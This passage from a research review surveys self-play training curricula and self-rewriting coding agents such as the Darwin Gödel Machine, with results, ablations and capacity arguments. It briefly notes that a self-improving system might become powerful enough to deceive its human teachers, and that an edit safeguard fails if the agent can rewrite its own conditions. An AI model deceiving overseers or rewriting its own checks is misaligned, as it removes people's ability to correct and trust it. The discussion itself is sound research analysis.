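Cowsik and colleagues also ran a test that the studies of R-Zero lacked. They assembled equal-sized collections of programs from increasingly long stretches of the proposer's training and trained a fresh network on each. Collections that extended later into training had higher epiplexity, and the networks trained on them predicted text, sound and images better. The proposer was therefore still adding useful material late in the run.

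The experiment used some natural data indirectly. No network trained on web text or DNA, but the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by measuring the loss on both.

A network first trained through self-play learned faster from real data than one with random starting weights. On audio, for example, it levelled off after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million. But most of its advantage had disappeared by the end of training, and the comparison excluded the computation used for self-play.

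### What each method takes from outside

None of these loops is completely closed:

| Method | What guides the proposer | What checks the solver's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Scores on hard problems with known answers | The proposer's own answers, unchecked |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Unproved theorems, and scoring rules that people wrote | Lean |
| AlphaProof's variants | One target problem | Lean |
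| *CompassPlay*, programming | 32 solved mathematics problems | Running the code |
| *SPICE* | Web documents | Answers based on the documents |
| SCOPE | Wikipedia articles | A frozen copy of the model, with criteria based on the article |
| Zero-data pretraining | The solver's own recent progress | Running the program |

Except for zero-data pretraining, every method also starts with a model that has already trained on a vast amount of human text.

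Outside documents provide facts that the model may not know, Lean and program runs keep mistakes out of the solver's training, and target problems guide what the proposer writes. The Lean experiments isolate the effect of the targets best, because the solver had a reliable verifier in every version and still gained nothing from self-written theorems when the proposer could not see the targets.

SOAR and Self-Guided Self-Play direct training towards problems that someone has already collected, so they would lose that direction once the solver had mastered them all. Zero-data pretraining has no such end point, but it also has no way to favour the skills that people want.

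### What a fitted ceiling can show

Self-Guided Self-Play's ceiling of 67.1% comes from fitting a formula that always has a ceiling, even if the real curve would eventually rise again. It therefore doesn't show that a third of the theorems are beyond the model. The formula also could not have predicted a sudden jump like the one Huang and colleagues saw when models trained on widely spaced difficulty levels.

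The lower ceilings in Bailey and colleagues' experiments were limits of the method. With the same model and target theorems, the ceiling rose when the proposer could see the targets, and probably rose again when it had a guide. Some of the theorems that reinforcement learning alone couldn't reach were therefore within the model's ability. Nothing suggests that the 67.1% ceiling is a different kind of limit. Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require a guide that learns along with the solver, because a theorem that is a good stepping stone early in training may be useless later.

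Some of the remaining third may be impossible. A language model judged which problems had translation errors, so the set probably still contains some false theorems. Other problems may be too hard for a model with 7 billion weights, since how much a model can learn depends partly on its capacity, and Bailey and colleagues tested only one size.

The floor in zero-data pretraining is more clearly connected to exhaustion. The proposer's programs contain no information about which words exist in English or what a cat looks like, so no amount of self-play can teach the solver these things. Cowsik and colleagues call this contingent information, as opposed to patterns that many kinds of data share. Their network's loss fell further when it went on to train on real data, so the network was not too small to reach a lower loss. The programs would therefore be nearly exhausted for predicting English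 text once the loss approached its floor, although the network might still be learning other patterns from them. The value of the floor is uncertain because it is extrapolated from the results of very small networks.

For the Lean theorems, a stronger prover could help separate the explanations. It could try to prove and disprove each theorem the small model had never solved, as AlphaProof does during its main training. Researchers could discard the theorems it disproved, since no model could have proved them. For each theorem it proved, they could train the small model on a series of easier theorems leading up to it. If the small model then learned to prove the theorem, the loop had failed to find the right intermediate theorems. If only larger models could learn it from the same series, the small model's capacity would more likely be the limit.

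## Agents that rewrite their own code

In the systems described so far, training changed a model's weights but not the human-written program around it. Other systems edit that program too. An edit can affect every later task, including making the next edit, so task order could matter more here than in ordinary training. Researchers proposed staged training for such systems long before language models could write working code, but they have rarely tested it.

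### Early proposals

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes OOPS, a 2002 system that solves a list of tasks in order by searching for programs. OOPS gives each candidate program a share of the search time that matches its assumed probability of being the solution. If a working program has probability P and runs for t seconds, the search finds it within about t/P seconds, apart from a constant factor. *The New AI*, an overview of the same work, calls this guarantee bias-optimality.

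A program that runs for one second and has a probability of one in a million could therefore take up to 12 days to find. But a long program can be short to write if it reuses code from earlier solutions, and this makes it more probable. If reuse raises the probability to one in a thousand, the search takes at most about 17 minutes. In Schmidhuber's experiments, OOPS used earlier solutions to find a piece of code that changed the probabilities guiding the rest of the search, which made the search about 1,000 times faster. It solved the 30-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, whose shortest solution takes more than a billion moves.

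Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, presents OOPS as self-improvement for curriculum learning. But people still have to supply the curriculum, and the speed-up depends on earlier tasks having something in common with later ones. OOPS also needs tasks where it can run a candidate program and check the result. *Goedel Machines* notes that OOPS does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, where the value of a behaviour may depend on rewards too far in the future to test.

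*POWERPLAY* (2011), also by Schmidhuber, removes the need for a list of tasks. The system searches through pairs of a new task and a change to the solver, starting with the simplest pairs. It accepts a pair if the old solver fails on the new task and the changed solver provably handles that task and all earlier ones. For example, a solver that can add two-digit numbers might extend itself to three digits.

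This rule prevents forgetting, but checking every earlier skill takes longer as the list grows. The rule also doesn't require new tasks to be useful, so the system, unlike a learner that seeks compression progress, could spend its time memorising arbitrary facts. The paper specifies the method and leaves experiments to separate work.

*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) describes a self-improving system with a human teacher in charge. The system starts from a small "seed" of knowledge, made up of tiny units that predict events and suggest actions, and learns by adding and deleting these units while it works. People set its main goals and constraints, which they can revise but the system cannot delete. As the system grows, people regularly test whether it understands these requirements, and they need to do so before it becomes powerful enough to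 deceive them.

Steunebrink and colleagues preferred making small, reversible changes and building trust in them through experience, rather than proving each change safe, because any proof about the real world rests on incomplete assumptions. The paper has no experiments, but it names an existing system, AERA, as a proof of concept. In a later talk, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Steunebrink (2017) argued that the teachers of such a system bear more responsibility than its programmers.

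### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their agent is a Python program built around a language model whose weights never change. At first it had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. Each iteration has four steps:

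1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the parent's record on a task, usually one it failed, and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes this improvement to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent rises with an agent's score α, the fraction of tasks it solved, and falls with its number of working children n. It is proportional to

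1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Suppose the archive holds one agent that scores 50% and has four children, and two agents without children that score 30% and 20%. Their selection weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.047, so the 30% agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, and the 20% agent still has an 18% chance.

Testing is expensive, so it happens in stages. Every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code usually go on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, agents that solve over 40% and rank in the top two attempt another 140. These stages save money on weak agents, but they are not a curriculum because the tasks don't adapt to what an agent can do.

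After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools to view selected lines and replace single passages, and learned to make several attempts and choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

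Some of the gains carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The agent developed on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the original agent by only about 1 percentage point with two other models.

#### Removing the archive or the self-editing

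Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the method changed. The Polyglot scores here come from a subset of the benchmark:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

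The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also had no selection by score, since each working agent replaced its parent whether it was better or worse. The version that always edits the best agent still selects by score, so it is a better test of whether weaker ancestors matter. It scored about 10 points below the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points below it on Polyglot. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the Polyglot gap, although the other versions may vary more.

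A weaker agent can lead to a better one if it contains a useful change that doesn't improve performance yet. A new editing tool might allow more precise changes but confuse the agent until a later edit improves the instructions. A system that always builds on the best agent would abandon the tool before that happened. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Similarly, transfer in POET let a walker improve on one course by training on another.

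The archive may also help simply by protecting against noisy evaluations. Each agent gets only one evaluation, and at a true success rate of 40%, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. Some agents that appear worse than their parents are just unlucky, and the archive keeps them available. The published scores don't show how much of the benefit came from real stepping stones and how much from this protection against noise.

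### What the agents learned from their failures

The failed task that prompts each edit is the closest thing this system has to a lesson. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) used the public logs to test whether these lessons worked. The system had picked the failed tasks at random, so if the lessons worked, a new agent should have solved the task that prompted its edit more often than other tasks its parent had failed.

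Over 145 edits, new agents were no more likely to solve the task in their lesson (8.3%) than the other tasks their parents had failed (11.6%). The difference could be due to chance, but the test would probably have detected an 8-point advantage for the lesson task. One reason for the lack of an advantage may be that the instructions asked for general improvements. For example, early in one run, three different failures all led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines.

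On SWE-bench, a typical edit fixed about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation of the run used edits that had no effect on average, with the same variation between edits and the same selection rules. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection among edits that don't help on average is therefore enough to explain the rising score, though the simulation can't prove that this is what happened.

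Self-editing more clearly increased the share of new agents that worked at all. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, against 33% when the original agent made every edit. The gap widened over time, probably because the original agent was editing code that was less and less like its own. But better agents did not make better edits, and the average gain per edit shrank over the generations, so the data don't support the idea that each improvement made the next one larger.

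If the lessons hardly influence the edits, reordering them is unlikely to help. Lessons can have more influence in a simpler system. In an experiment by He, a small language model revised its own written instructions after seeing a question it had failed. Showing it a particular failed question raised the chance of fixing that question by 20 percentage points, compared with showing it another failure of the same type. A second small model showed no significant effect. Accuracy on new questions rose mainly when many failures shared one cause that the model could edit, such as a planted rule to round answers to the nearest ten. A curriculum for self-editing agents might therefore work better if it selected failures by how many others share their cause, rather than by difficulty.

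### Later systems

Several successors changed how the system chooses parents or plans edits. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants 40 of 140, while agent B solved 18 of 60 and its descendants 82 of 140. The pooled rates are 35% for A and 50% for B, so the system favours B even though A itself scored higher. This measure identifies stepping stones directly, but only after their descendants have started to do well.

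*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each edit on comparisons across tasks and family lines instead of on a single failure. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that produces the edits, and that they have improved in several fields besides programming. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), each exploratory edit addresses one stated limitation, which makes it easier to tell what each edit did.

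The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes the test itself. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues started by observing, in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), that earlier systems kept the same evaluator throughout. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge article about the work, Iacob argued that the test limits how good such an agent can become. This is slightly too strong, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents also improved on tests they had not trained for, but a search can't select for a difference that its test doesn't detect.

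In one recent system, AI evaluators improve alongside the agents they judge. The evaluator stays the same within each phase so that scores are comparable. Between phases, the system replaces the evaluator with a challenger if the challenger agrees better with a fixed set of trusted judgements, and deletes the scores that depended on the old evaluator.

On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, a search that used only the benchmark's tests stopped finding better agents, and its best agent solved 75.0% of new tasks. A search that added an evolving code reviewer continued to improve, and its best agent solved 82.1%. The first search therefore levelled off before reaching the limit of the underlying model. The reviewer also used information from a collection of accepted and rejected code changes, so the gain may not be due only to its evolution.

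### Must capacity stay bounded or grow?

An agent that can rewrite itself without limit may become too flexible to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analysed this problem using the VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity. The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. Polynomials of degree 19, for instance, can perfectly fit any such labels for 20 points on a line, even random ones. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit will eventually memorise its data.

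Learning theory offers a guarantee against this. For some families of rules, a known number of examples is enough to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process generates the data. Wang and colleagues proved that this guarantee still holds when an agent modifies itself if and only if the set of all rules the agent could ever reach has a finite VC dimension.

They also propose a safeguard that accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions. The edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by a clear margin, and the new rules must stay within a family chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K(m) for m training examples. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount τ. If the error starts at 40%, the best possible is 10% and τ is 2 points, the system can accept at most 15 edits, so it must eventually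 plateau, even if smaller improvements remain. The safeguard fails if the agent can rewrite the conditions.

This seems to contradict the argument by Liu, Qi and colleagues that a self-play system must increase its capacity to keep improving. The two are compatible if capacity grows more slowly than the data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the gap between the agent's error and the best possible in its family is at most √(K/m). Suppose K equals √m:

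| Examples m | Capacity K | √(K/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

Capacity rises tenfold, but the possible error from overfitting still shrinks. That error would not shrink if the capacity limit K grew in proportion to the amount of data m. Wang and colleagues allow K to grow with the data, though this gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data instead of a single one for unlimited growth. The conflict arises when capacity grows too fast for the data, or when a single capacity limit never rises.

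A system that loses the guarantee of learning from every possible source of data may still learn from a particular one. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that writes its own tasks, because its proof assumes independent examples from a source that never changes, and a curriculum changes the source on purpose.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can change its program but not the weights of its language model. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues that if the model and other outside resources stay fixed, an agent that rewrites itself can compute only what some program could already compute with them. That limit is probably far above what current agents achieve, since some programs use the same model much better than others. But Zhang and colleagues recognise that the model limits their system, and suggest letting future versions retrain the model.

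### A rare test of a curriculum

Most self-rewriting agents use the same benchmark throughout, so their results can't show what a curriculum would add. One practical reason to keep the benchmark fixed is that, as *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a score alone doesn't show what has improved once the tasks, the learner and the evaluator all change. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) comes close to an exception because its agent creates programming tasks aimed at its own weaknesses, but it trains the model's weights rather than rewriting the agent's program.

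Iacob and colleagues tested an ordered curriculum on self-rewriting agents. The agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. In one group of searches, the researchers scored the agents on how well the robot learned to walk forward. In the other, they began with the same task, then added an obstacle to the robot's path and made the obstacle larger in stages. They then tested the best agents on making the robot jump, a task that neither group had practised.

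| Search | Average jumping score | Searches that produced a jump | Computation (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 0.306 | 3 of 5 | 48.3 million |
| Growing obstacle | 0.365 | 5 of 5 | 53.8 million |

The curriculum raised the average score by 19% and used 11% more computation. The evidence is weak because each group had only five searches. If the two methods were equally good and eight of the ten searches produced a jump, there would be a 22% chance that all five curriculum searches were among them.

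The obstacles may also have helped for a reason unrelated to their order. Jumping is more useful to a robot that must get past an obstacle than to one on open ground, so the second group practised a task closer to the final test. A third group that faced the same obstacles in random order would show whether meeting the smaller ones first made a difference.
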